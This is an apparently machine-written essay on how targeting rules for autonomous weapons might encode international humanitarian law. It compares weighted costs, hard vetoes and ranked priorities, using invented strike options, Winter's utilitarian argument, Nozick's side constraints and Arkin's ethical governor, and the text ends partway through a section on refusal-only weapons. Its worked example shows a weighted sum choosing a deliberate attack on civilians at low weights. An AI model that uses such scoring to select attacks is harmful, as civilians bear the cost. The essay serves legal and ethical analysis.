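# Weighted costs, hard limits and ranked priorities in encoding the law of targeting

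## What the law of targeting requires and what a decision rule does

A weapon that selects its own targets, or a program that proposes targets to a commander, needs a rule for choosing among possible attacks. The rule's designer has to decide how it will account for the protection of civilians. It can treat civilian deaths as a cost that enough military gain outweighs. It can set a limit on civilian deaths that rules out some attacks regardless of their military gain. Or it can rank sparing civilians above or below military gain. These designs can lead to different choices from the same list of attacks, and the law of targeting already governs which attacks a person may launch.

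The law of targeting is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict. Its central treaty text on the choice of targets is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which lawyers usually call Additional Protocol I. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), matches each of the treaty's rules on attack with a rule of customary law, which generally binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

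The same paper defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. How a decision rule handles civilian harm hardly matters to the result in those places, but it begins to matter as armed forces use these weapons against more kinds of targets and in more settings, and as they bring artificial intelligence into targeting. The ICRC reports both trends.

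No treaty deals specifically with these systems as a class. On 21 November 2026 a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate one, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that opposed the mandate. A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Until then, designers work under existing law.

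### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I sets out the rule of distinction. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". This rule applies "in all circumstances", and the article also forbids attacking civilians in reprisal. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

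Article 52 sets a two-part test for objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective while that use lasts and probably at no other time. Military advantage is therefore part of the rule of distinction, but only as one condition for treating an object as a target. Even a very large advantage does not make up for a missing contribution to military action, and the test for when a civilian loses protection does not mention advantage.

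Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. If there is doubt about an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, it is presumed not to be serving military action. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has similar guidance for its own forces. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

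An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits an attack when the expected incidental harm (death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination) would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both harm and advantage are judged by what the attacker could expect when deciding, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The ICRC includes indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, which matters most in cities, where damage to infrastructure spreads. It counts a military advantage only if the gain is substantial and relatively close, which excludes speculative gains.

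The advantage of a strike also depends on what counts as the attack. A number of states insist on assessing the attack as a whole. If loitering munitions strike several radars as part of a larger assault on an enemy's air defences, the advantage of each strike may include its contribution to that assault. A strike that isn't part of a larger attack has to be judged on its own advantage. The Protocol does not define "excessive", and lawyers disagree about how to apply the term.

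Article 57 sets out the precautions that those who plan or decide on an attack must take. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and refrain from an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. Where circumstances permit, they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Nothing in the article may be read as authorising attacks on civilians.

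Precautions add options to an attack decision, such as observing for another hour, using a smaller warhead or choosing a different weapon. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon may have to switch to another weapon if that is feasible and would reduce the harm. A program that compares only its own possible strikes may therefore consider too few options.

The law also never requires an attack. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, stress that IHL permits force against lawful targets under certain conditions and leaves soldiers free to hold fire. They worry that an autonomous weapon could apply all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time. They concede that engineers might one day build a system that holds back where the law would let it shoot, though they see few signs of states planning one. A decision rule should therefore always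 include holding fire among its options. If it only screens out unlawful attacks, it still needs a way to decide whether to carry out a lawful one.

### Who the law binds

The duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons stated that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines". Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report broad support for this view among 27 legal experts who met in Stockholm in November 2022. States increasingly treat autonomous functions as tools, which people may use to establish or check the information behind their decisions. A machine's decision rule is such a tool, and only the commander, programmer or state acting through it can comply with the law or break it.

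Views differ on how much of the judgement people may build into the tool. Many states and the ICRC hold that distinction, proportionality and precautions require judgements about a particular situation, which technical indicators cannot replace. At the Stockholm meeting, some participants held that such judgements stay valid only if people make them reasonably close in time to the attack. The United States and the United Kingdom hold that the three rules do not prevent heavy reliance on autonomous functions, provided that the decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. In their view, a person may exercise the judgement well in advance if the technology and circumstances allow.

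A decision rule is part of this dispute because it is a judgement made in advance. Someone sets the value of a civilian life in the formula, or the test an attack must pass, perhaps months before the system encounters a particular street or convoy. The ICRC argues that because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what will trigger it, or when and where, the user must ensure at activation that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period of operation. It regards using a system whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict as firing blind. A designer who accepts this view has to know how a rule behaves in every situation where it might apply, including unusual ones.

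### What a decision rule does

A decision rule takes a set of options and returns one of them. The system first lists each possible strike, with its target, weapon and timing, along with the option of holding fire. It then estimates the results of each option, here the military advantage and the harm to civilians. Next it ranks the options, removes some of them, or does both, to select one. An autonomous weapon acts on that option, while a program that supports a commander recommends it.

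The three ways of treating civilian protection differ in how they remove or rank:

- A weighted sum gives each option one number, its advantage minus a weight times its expected civilian harm, and returns the option with the highest number.
- A veto, or hard constraint, removes every option that fails a test, whatever its advantage.
- Lexical priority ranks the options on one aim and turns to a second aim only between options that tie on the first, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter of a word only when the first letters match.

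Designers can combine the three forms of rule. A hard limit usually needs another rule alongside it, because several options may satisfy the limit and the system must still select one. None of the three forms can correct a fault in the earlier steps. A rule cannot select an option that nobody listed, and if the system has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, all three forms start from that mistake.

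### Five invented options

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Its numbers describe no real weapon, target or operation. Suppose a system can choose among four possible attacks or hold fire.

| Option | Aimed at | Advantage score | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a military objective | 10 | 6 |
| B | a military objective | 9 | 2 |
| C | a military objective | 3 | 0.2 |
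| D | civilians | 14 | 3 |
| Hold fire | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives averages over possible outcomes. The 0.2 for option C could mean a one-in-five chance that a single civilian dies. The 6 for option A could mean six nearly certain deaths or a one-in-ten chance of sixty, and the table does not distinguish between the two. The example also leaves out injuries and damage to civilian objects, which count under the law, and treats the identity of each target as certain.

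Option D's score of 14 measures its effect on the enemy, for instance the pressure that civilian deaths would put on an enemy government, and none of that is lawful military advantage. The three deaths are not incidental harm either, because the purpose of the attack is to kill civilians. Yet someone who saw only the two columns of numbers would prefer D to A, since it has a higher score and half the deaths. Only the "Aimed at" column shows why D is unlawful, so a rule that doesn't use that column cannot take the reason into account.

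The choice among the attacks on military objectives is one of degree. Compared with B, A has one more point of advantage and four more expected deaths, while C has six fewer points and 1.8 fewer expected deaths. The Protocol gives no figures for such trade-offs, so the table alone cannot establish whether A, or even B, would be disproportionate. Which of the five options will a weighted sum select, which will a veto allow, and which will a lexical ranking put first? How far does each result depend on a setting that somebody chose beforehand?

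The example assumes that advantage and harm can be expressed as numbers, which many lawyers dispute. The ICRC holds that no quantitative formula can fully capture the definitions of a combatant and a military objective, and that no one can convert the judgement of whether a person is protected into numerical values for a target profile. By contrast, Bruun and colleagues report that a handful of states and experts believe the law as such poses no obstacle to systems that compute elements of military advantage and incidental loss. Several participants in Stockholm replied that users of such a system would have to be willing to put numbers on the values they attach to different factors.

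Military advantage is harder to quantify than deaths, which have a natural unit even when the forecast is uncertain. A score of 10 for military advantage in the table is somebody's judgement, not a count of anything. Before an army could use such scores in a weighted sum, it would have to decide who sets them and on what evidence.

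## Civilian harm as a weighted cost in one objective

Written as a formula, the weighted sum gives each option a score, U:

U = advantage − w × expected civilian deaths

Holding fire brings no advantage and no deaths, so its U is always 0, and the system attacks only if some attack scores above 0.

The weight w sets how many points of advantage one expected civilian death cancels. At w = 2, option B scores 9 − 2 × 2 = 5, because its two expected deaths cancel four of its nine points. When the only alternative is to hold fire, w is also the minimum number of points per expected death at which the system will attack. B offers 4.5 points per expected death, so it beats holding fire at any weight below 4.5. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses a similar number, R, in a framework for cyber weapons. It defines R as the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage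 to harm and links it to the treaty's proportionality rule, although the treaty gives no figure.

The effect of the weight w depends on the scale of the advantage scores. If an analyst doubles every score and leaves w unchanged, each civilian death counts for half as much relative to advantage. Whoever assigns the scores therefore helps determine how much civilian deaths count.

A fuller formula would add injuries and damage to civilian objects, each with its own weight. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec in June 2016. They agreed that civilian life counts for more than civilian property, but did not agree on whether property damage could ever be serious enough to outweigh a single life. A weighted sum settles that question even if the designer hasn't considered it, because if a destroyed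 shop has any weight, enough destroyed shops will outweigh a person's life.

### Who could set the weight

A programmer could set a default value for w, a commander could set it for each operation, or a defence ministry could fix it for the whole force. An army could also infer w from its own past decisions. Suppose it had approved attacks like B and refused attacks like A, when the alternative each time was to hold fire. Approving B implies that w is below 4.5, and refusing A, which offers ten points for six expected deaths, implies that w is above about 1.67. Some armies may have the records to do this, since the Quebec experts noted that technologically advanced militaries usually document their targeting decisions. The experts disagreed over whether states should publish those records after a war.

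Outsiders would find it hard to contest the weight given to civilian harm. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) argues that what counts as proportionate depends entirely on who interprets the rule, and that a military power can use legal language to lend authority to attacks that kill many civilians. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, also argues that parameters coded into a targeting system can make incidental killing more or less acceptable. The weight is such a parameter, and it affects every attack the system considers.

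### Winter's argument from Bentham

Elliot Winter argues in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018) that the law of proportionality already requires this kind of weighing. Winter proposes a principle for an algorithm but does not write one out. The algorithm would give each gain and harm of an attack a value, add up the gains and the harms, and compare the totals. Winter takes this method from Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form.

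Winter argues that machines will not exercise judgement for decades, so people must turn their own judgements into clear standards beforehand. The evidence is a survey in which AI experts gave 2040 as their median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. That forecast is dated, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because even a very capable machine needs a standard that its users accept. A German expert commission on driverless cars let manufacturers program cars to reduce the number of injuries but left choices between one life and another to the driver. Winter explains that weapons cannot copy this approach, because a weapon may have no time to hand over control, or an enemy may be jamming its signals. This supports the need for a standard set in advance, but it doesn't rebut the view of the ICRC and many states that the legal judgement must concern a particular situation.

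Winter's central claim is that proportionality "simply is a utilitarian principle". Bentham approves of an act if it adds more to happiness than it takes away, and on Winter's reading an attack is proportionate if its gain exceeds its harm. Winter does not defend utilitarianism as a moral theory, and says no defence is needed because the law has already adopted it, rightly or wrongly. But the Protocol prohibits "excessive" harm, and it is not obvious that harm becomes excessive exactly when it exceeds the gain.

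The comparison with Bentham is also weaker than Winter suggests. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham repeats the calculation for every person whose interests an act affects. The law of targeting does not do this. An essay in Boston Review points out that people do not ordinarily count harm to enemy combatants against a military mission. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka identifies further departures from Bentham's method in the ethics of war. Only some benefits of an act count, and how a benefit or harm comes about can decide whether it counts. Harms an act directly causes also weigh more than the benefits it produces. Hurka concludes that the theory assesses consequences "in a deontological way", meaning under rules about what may count and how much. A programmer could still write all of this as a weighted sum, by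 leaving some effects out and raising w, so Hurka's objection applies more to the label "utilitarian" than to the formula.

Winter explicitly leaves distinction for another article, although separating targets from non-targets is "a prerequisite of any proportionality assessment". The argument therefore applies to a list that already excludes option D. It does not support using a single sum to rank lawful and unlawful attacks together.

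Winter's default is to include every gain and harm in the sum, since leaving out real ones distorts the result. Many states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, and Winter accepts that reading if they also count the wider harm, including long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. A state that counts broad gains but only narrow harms gets the same effect as one that lowers w. Winter does make one large exclusion. Because the parties may direct operations only against military objectives, killing or injuring civilians or damaging their property offers no military advantage and cannot count as a gain. Hurka describes this kind of filter, which a sum of everyone's pleasures and pains would not contain.

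The calculation also needs a common unit. Winter, borrowing from the legal scholars Newton and May, proposes to express gain as lives saved and injuries prevented, and harm as lives lost and injuries inflicted. Gregor Noll (2013) argues that proportionality presupposes some third element to which both civilian losses and military advantage relate. Lives are a reasonable candidate, and they fit targets such as a rocket crew about to fire on a town. They are a poor fit for a target such as a bridge, because the lives an army saves by taking it depend on how the rest of the campaign goes. Such a long forecast is hard to reconcile with a legal test limited to concrete and direct advantage.

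Even a perfect common unit would not determine w. One expert in Quebec described an attack that kills civilians incidentally but prevents an unlawful enemy attack on other civilians. Both sides of the comparison are civilian lives, yet Gisel records that the question of how to balance them remained. If the lives saved are those of the attacker's own soldiers, w sets how many soldiers' lives the force will give up to spare one civilian. Winter notes that governments already put prices on life, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2016 figure of $9.6 million for a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar figure but stresses that it does not value individual lives. These figures show that officials can agree on a number, but not which number would be right for an attack.

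Winter bases the calculation on Bentham's list of what affects the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, its chance of being followed by sensations of the same or the opposite kind, and the number of people it affects. Bentham then adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains. Several of these factors are easy to adapt, with certainty becoming a probability and the number of people becoming a count of deaths. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the procedure strictly before every moral judgement, only to keep it in mind. Winter replies that computers have removed the obstacle. Computers do remove the labour of adding up, but Bentham's list still gives no way to weigh destroying a radar against killing a passer-by.

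Finally, Winter expects policy makers, lawyers, ethicists and officers to set the values before deployment, away from the danger and confusion of battle. States might publish the values, and might even agree to give harm more weight than the law now demands. Jeroen van den Boogaard's *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity* also offers reasons for giving extra weight to preventing civilian harm.

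The best evidence suggests that experts would struggle to agree on such a number. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people apply proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens judged how much civilian harm was legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded to the relevant factors, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the missing number as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted casualties, and said, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that the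 disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

A committee's weight would therefore depend heavily on its members. But commanders who decide case by case disagree in the same way, and their implicit weights are harder to see. Winter's proposal would make the weight consistent within a force and, if the state published it, open to criticism, but it would not make the weight correct.

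### The weighted sum on the five options

Winter's argument assumes a list of lawful attacks. The invented example from the previous section shows why that assumption matters. For each of five weights, the table gives the U of each option and the option that the sum returns, first with D on the list and then with D removed. Holding fire scores 0 at every weight.

| w | A | B | C | D | Returned with D | Returned without D |
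|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 2.98 | 13.7 | D | A |
| 2 | −2 | 5 | 2.6 | 8 | D | B |
| 3.6 | −11.6 | 1.8 | 2.28 | 3.2 | D | C |
| 5 | −20 | −1 | 2 | −1 | C | C |
| 20 | −110 | −31 | −1 | −46 | Hold fire | Hold fire |

The choice switches where two options have equal scores. D and C tie when 14 − 3w = 3 − 0.2w, which gives w = 11 ÷ 2.8, or about 3.93. C ties with holding fire when 3 − 0.2w = 0, which gives w = 15. With D available, the highest-scoring option is D, the attack on civilians, when w is below about 3.93, C when w is between about 3.93 and 15, and holding fire when w is above 15.

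With D removed, the sum selects A when w is below 0.25, B from 0.25 to about 3.33, C from there to 15, and hold fire above 15. A small error in w can change the choice. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a robot whose programmers encoded harms as negative utilities, and warns that a typing error could completely reverse such a robot's priorities. Here, mistyping w = 2 as w = 0.2 would switch the choice from B to A and triple the expected deaths.

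While D is on the list, no weight gives B the highest score, even though no other option offers at least as much advantage with fewer deaths. A lottery that picks D about 64 per cent of the time and C the rest would give two expected deaths, the same as B, but an average of about 10.07 points of advantage against B's 9. The lottery's average score is therefore higher than B's at every weight, so at least one of C and D must also score higher than B.

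This is a general limit of weighted sums. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, explains that when every weight is positive, the sum always returns an efficient option, meaning that no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on another. But some efficient options may not appear under any combination of weights. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums tend to pick extremes and miss compromises. *ParetoChat* (2026), a chat interface for choices with several objectives, can work around the problem by running a weighted sum within upper and lower bounds on each objective. Here, an upper bound of two expected deaths would let some weights select B by ruling out A and D, but such a bound is a veto rather than a weighted cost.

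### One weight with two jobs

When one sum ranks all five options, w must both set how much civilian harm counts against advantage in choosing between lawful attacks and keep the system from attacking civilians. One value may not suit both purposes. Suppose the responsible officers judge B the best of the lawful attacks and so want a weight between 0.25 and 3.33. At every weight in that range, the sum selects D, which is unlawful. To prevent this, they must raise w above 3.93, but the system then chooses C over B, giving up six points of advantage to spare 1.8 expected deaths. The officers would accept that loss only to exclude D.

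The weight needed to exclude D also depends on D's numbers, although the ban on attacking civilians applies regardless of them. If D were expected to kill one civilian instead of three, excluding it would take a higher weight, because the sum would select D at any weight below 13.75.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) respond to the claim that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence. They argue that building general AI around one scalar reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, and they favour models that keep several objectives explicit. D is a small example of this broader concern, because the single score no longer contains the fact that made D unlawful.

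### Scoring unlawful gains as zero

A designer can reply that the example scores D wrongly. On Winter's account of lawful advantage, nothing gained by harming civilians counts as military advantage, so D's advantage score should be 0, not 14, and its U becomes −3w. That is below the U for holding fire at any positive w, so D is never chosen. The results are then the same as if D were not on the list, and w only has to set the trade-offs between lawful attacks.

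The reply works if the designer gives the whole option no credit. Suppose the attack on civilians would also destroy an army truck worth four points. If the designer cancels only the gain from harming civilians, the option keeps those four points. At w = 1 it scores 4 − 3 = 1, and the system will choose it when no better attack is available. To prevent this, the designer has to make the score depend on whom the attack is aimed at and give no credit for any attack aimed at civilians.

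But the ban on attacking civilians is now part of the definition of advantage. A yes-or-no test of the target enforces distinction before any weighing, although the formula looks like a pure trade-off. Someone who checks only w will not find that test, and someone who revises the scoring may weaken it without meaning to. The definition of advantage is also in dispute. Winter cites the lawyer Dieter Fleck's view that military action must always aim to influence the adversary's political will. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found an Ethiopian attack on a power station proportionate partly because Ethiopia intended it to press Eritrea towards a ceasefire. D's original 14 points were also for political pressure. An analyst who counts such pressure as an advantage when the target is a power station must still not count it when the targets are civilians, and only the test of the target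 ensures this. A designer could instead keep the 14 points and subtract a separate large penalty for unlawful targets, but that would turn the ban into another cost.

### Where the weighted sum works well

Once the list contains only lawful attacks, the weighted sum is useful because it compares every option with every other and always returns an answer. That answer may be to hold fire, so a system that used the sum would not attack merely because the law allowed it to.

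The weighted objective also responds to small changes in harm. With w = 2, B scores 5. If a smaller warhead cut B's expected deaths from 2 to 1.5 and its advantage from 9 to 8.5, B would score 5.5 and the system would switch to the smaller warhead. If the smaller warhead reduced the advantage by more than one point, the system would keep the larger one. So w also determines how much advantage the system will give up for a precaution.

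The sum counts each additional death the same, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* describes "psychic numbing", in which people often value a life highly when it is the only one at risk but less as the number of deaths grows. Slovic and Cohen recommend that military leaders use decision analysis to counter such biases. An explicit weight would partly counter them, although it cannot correct for a bias in the people who chose it.

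The objective needs no special rule for probabilities either, since expected deaths already include them. The advantage score can include an attack's chance of success in the same way. If B had an even chance of success, its expected advantage would fall from 9 to 4.5. At w = 2, its total would drop from 5 to 0.5, and the system would choose C, whose total is 2.6. A designer who regards a one-in-ten chance of sixty deaths as worse than six certain deaths would have to make the cost of deaths rise faster than their number.

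## Civilian protection as a veto on options

When the designer in the previous section scored unlawful gains as zero, a yes-or-no test of the target kept D from winning. A veto makes that test a separate step. The designer writes one or more tests, the system deletes every option that fails any of them, and only then does it compare the rest. In the simplest version it compares military advantage alone:

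return the option with the highest advantage among those that pass every test

Suppose the only test is that an attack must target a military objective. Option D fails, so its 14 points no longer count. Of the remaining options, A has the highest advantage, so the simplest version returns A, with its six expected deaths. The test excludes the attack on civilians but does not distinguish A from B, because both pass.

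To get B, the designer has to change the procedure. The second step could use the weighted sum instead of advantage alone, which selects B at w = 2 now that D has been removed. Alternatively, a second test could remove any attack with more than two expected deaths, which eliminates A and leaves B with the highest advantage.

Either way, D's numbers no longer influence the result. If analysts raised D's score from 14 to 14,000, the system would still return B.

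The order of the steps also matters. A system might rank all five options first and test only the winner. At w = 2 the winner is D, with 8 points. D fails the test, and if the program stops there, the system holds fire even though B is available. To reach B, the program has to remove D and rank again.

A pass-or-fail test also doesn't distinguish between passing options by how much harm they would do. If the limit were six expected deaths instead of two, a system that compared only military advantage would choose A over B, accepting four more expected deaths for one more point of advantage. The duty to minimise incidental harm still applies below the limit, so a veto needs a second step that compares expected deaths among the remaining options.

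### When no attack passes

If every option fails, the formula has no option to return, but the weapon will still do something. This cannot happen in the example, because the designer put holding fire on the list and worded both tests in a way that lets it pass.

In a hypothetical case, a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, which would kill about 30 residents, and every available strike on the crew would kill at least three bystanders. A limit of two expected civilian deaths per attack would rule out every strike but allow holding fire, because holding fire isn't an attack. If the limit instead applied to the civilian deaths that result from any option, it would rule out holding fire as well.

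The designer then has to supply a default. The system could hold fire anyway, carry out whichever option kills the fewest people, or ask a commander. If it chooses the option with the fewest deaths, the limit no longer rules anything out. Asking a commander takes time and a working radio link. Holding fire is consistent with a law that never requires an attack, and it does the least damage if the weapon has misread the scene. In this case it also leaves the residents exposed to the rockets, so a designer who makes it the default has decided who bears the risk when the rule doesn't settle the choice. It isn't clear what holding fire means for a bomb already in the air, since the bomb has to come down somewhere and someone has to decide in advance where.

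### Side constraints and the goal of fewer violations

One wording of the test limits what the system itself does, and the other limits what happens, whoever causes it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), calls a limit on one's own actions a side constraint. The book is political philosophy, but its formula for pursuing a goal under side constraints matches the veto. The agent rules out acts that would violate a constraint, then chooses the remaining act that best serves the goal.

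Nozick contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which makes respect for rights part of the goal. The aim is to minimise the total of rights violations in society, weighted by how serious they are. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and punishing a person known to be innocent would calm it. The punishment would violate one person's rights but prevent worse violations, so the goal of minimising violations favours it, while a side constraint against punishing the innocent forbids it.

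Suppose a machine's goal is to minimise the total number of attacks on civilians, by anyone, and an armed group is preparing to attack three villages. The machine predicts that the group would call off all three attacks if the machine struck the homes of the fighters' families. One attack is fewer than three, so the machine strikes the families. A side constraint against attacking civilians would rule out that strike, even if the machine had no lawful way to stop the group and the three attacks went ahead.

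In the law of targeting, the ban on attacking civilians works as a side constraint, because it applies even to reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy back into obeying the law. If a designer instead encodes the goal "minimise attacks on civilians", the system can select an unlawful attack on civilians when that attack is expected to prevent a larger number of others.

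Side constraints can look paradoxical because they forbid an attack on civilians even when it would prevent more such attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* traces the puzzle to two assumptions: that killing is wrong because of its bad results, and that the bad results of several killings add up. Nozick rejects the second. One person may accept a visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the discomfort and gets the benefit. Society is not a single person who can make that trade. When an official sacrifices one individual for others, the others benefit, and the victim, who has only one life, gets nothing in return.

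This argument supports side constraints, but it may not show that they are absolute. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons could count heavily against sacrificing anyone and still leave room for exceptions. Nozick concedes that an argument against maximising does not by itself establish side constraints, since other structures are possible. He also leaves open whether a constraint gives way when keeping it would bring about a "catastrophic moral horror". A programmer can't leave that question open, because the code either contains an exception or it doesn't. The Protocol settles it for attacks on civilians by banning them in all circumstances.

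Incidental harm is a separate problem. Nozick imagines innocent people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tanks, asks whether a defender may knowingly injure them, and declines to answer. Options A, B and C raise a similar question, because each could kill people who are not its target. If the designer extended the veto to every attack that might kill a civilian, the only option left would be to hold fire, since even C has 0.2 expected deaths. The law does not ban all such attacks, so a designer who wants to follow it needs a further rule for incidental harm.

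### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin worked on a program with both parts. According to Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*, Arkin argues that armed robots might follow the rules of war better than people do. Robots can accept more risk to themselves while confirming a target, and they don't act out of fear or anger. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, adds that Arkin asked only that robots do better than human soldiers, and that he cited a US Army survey in which some soldiers returning from Iraq condoned abuse and torture.

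In 2009 Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, funded by the US Army, demonstrated a prototype "ethical governor" in simulation. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, and it sits between the software that proposes an action and the controls that carry it out. If the action involves lethal force, the governor either allows that force or blocks it. Because the governor tests only the action proposed to it, a block could leave the robot idle when a lawful option exists. The governor therefore reports the failed constraint to the planning software, which can then try another plan.

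The governor stores each constraint as a record with a plain-language description, a source and a logical formula. Prohibitions from the law of war go into long-term memory, and the design requires two-key permission to change them. Rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when to shoot, go into short-term memory for a single mission. Each record has a switch that turns the constraint on or off, partly so an operator can override it. How firm the veto is therefore depends on who controls the switch as well as on the formula.

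Once the system has identified a target with enough certainty, the governor checks the prohibitions, and a single match blocks the attack. It then checks the obligations, and the robot shoots only if at least one active rule of engagement requires force. This second check partly addresses Shany and Shereshevsky's worry about a weapon that uses all the force the law allows, because legal permission alone is not enough to start an attack. But one obligation in the demonstration required the robot to engage enemy convoys, and an order that broad brings the worry back.

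If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches for a way to carry it out. It starts with the most effective weapon and tests the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discarding any that breach a prohibition. For each remaining position, it estimates what the team called carnage, a total that covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly troops, and it keeps the position with the lowest total. It then compares the expected damage with a table that sets a limit for each of five levels of military necessity.

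| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 | medium |
| 4 | medium |
| 5 (highest) | high |

If the damage is too high, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is left, it blocks the attack. The team described the values in the table as purely hypothetical, and the law of targeting doesn't supply real ones. An army using such a table would have to decide how many deaths count as "low" and who assigns the level of necessity. A programmer using a weighted sum faces much the same questions when choosing w and scoring advantage.

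The team tested the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The drone's mission had a necessity level of 2, and it could attack only inside two designated zones. For the test, the rest of the drone's software proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In one scenario, the drone found a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the strike under a prohibition on attacking targets near such landmarks. It never used the table, so a higher level of necessity would not have changed the result.

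In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition covered the convoy itself, and the order to engage convoys applied. The governor rejected release positions from which a bomb would damage the hospital, because the law of war forbids such damage. It also rejected positions from which a bomb would damage the apartment building, because the target's importance justified only limited damage. It then approved a strike from a position that would spare both buildings, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

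The same program therefore vetoes some harms and trades off others. It protects the hospital at every level of necessity. Whether it protects the apartment building depends on the table, and at level 5 a strike that damaged the building could pass if the search found nothing less harmful. The people in the taxi are protected only by the search for the lowest total. Nozick describes a comparable arrangement, in which someone lends out a tool on condition that the borrower respects a constraint unless breaking it would gain more than a set amount. He remarks that the object remains a tool even with regard to that constraint. By his standard, the penalty that protects the apartment residents is not a side constraint, even though it rises with the damage.

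The governor starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose damage the table allows. It therefore finds the least harmful position for that weapon, which may not be the least harmful attack overall. In the team's invented weapon data, a Hellfire missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and the bomb endangers them within 2,000, but the missile has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy, against 90 per cent for the bomb. Once the table allows the bomb, the program never compares the missile's lower risk to civilians with its lower chance of success. The duty to choose the means of attack that minimise incidental harm calls for that comparison.

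### Weapons that can only refuse

A narrower design drops the search and the table and keeps only the refusal to strike protected targets. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call the governor the most advanced prototype of its kind, but they expect that a machine reasoning about everything ethics permits would make mistakes, some of them fatal. Their alternative is "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. People choose the target through the normal military process, and the weapon carries a short, hard-coded list of what it must not hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight. If any of these appears unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon does not carry out the order and switches to a failsafe.

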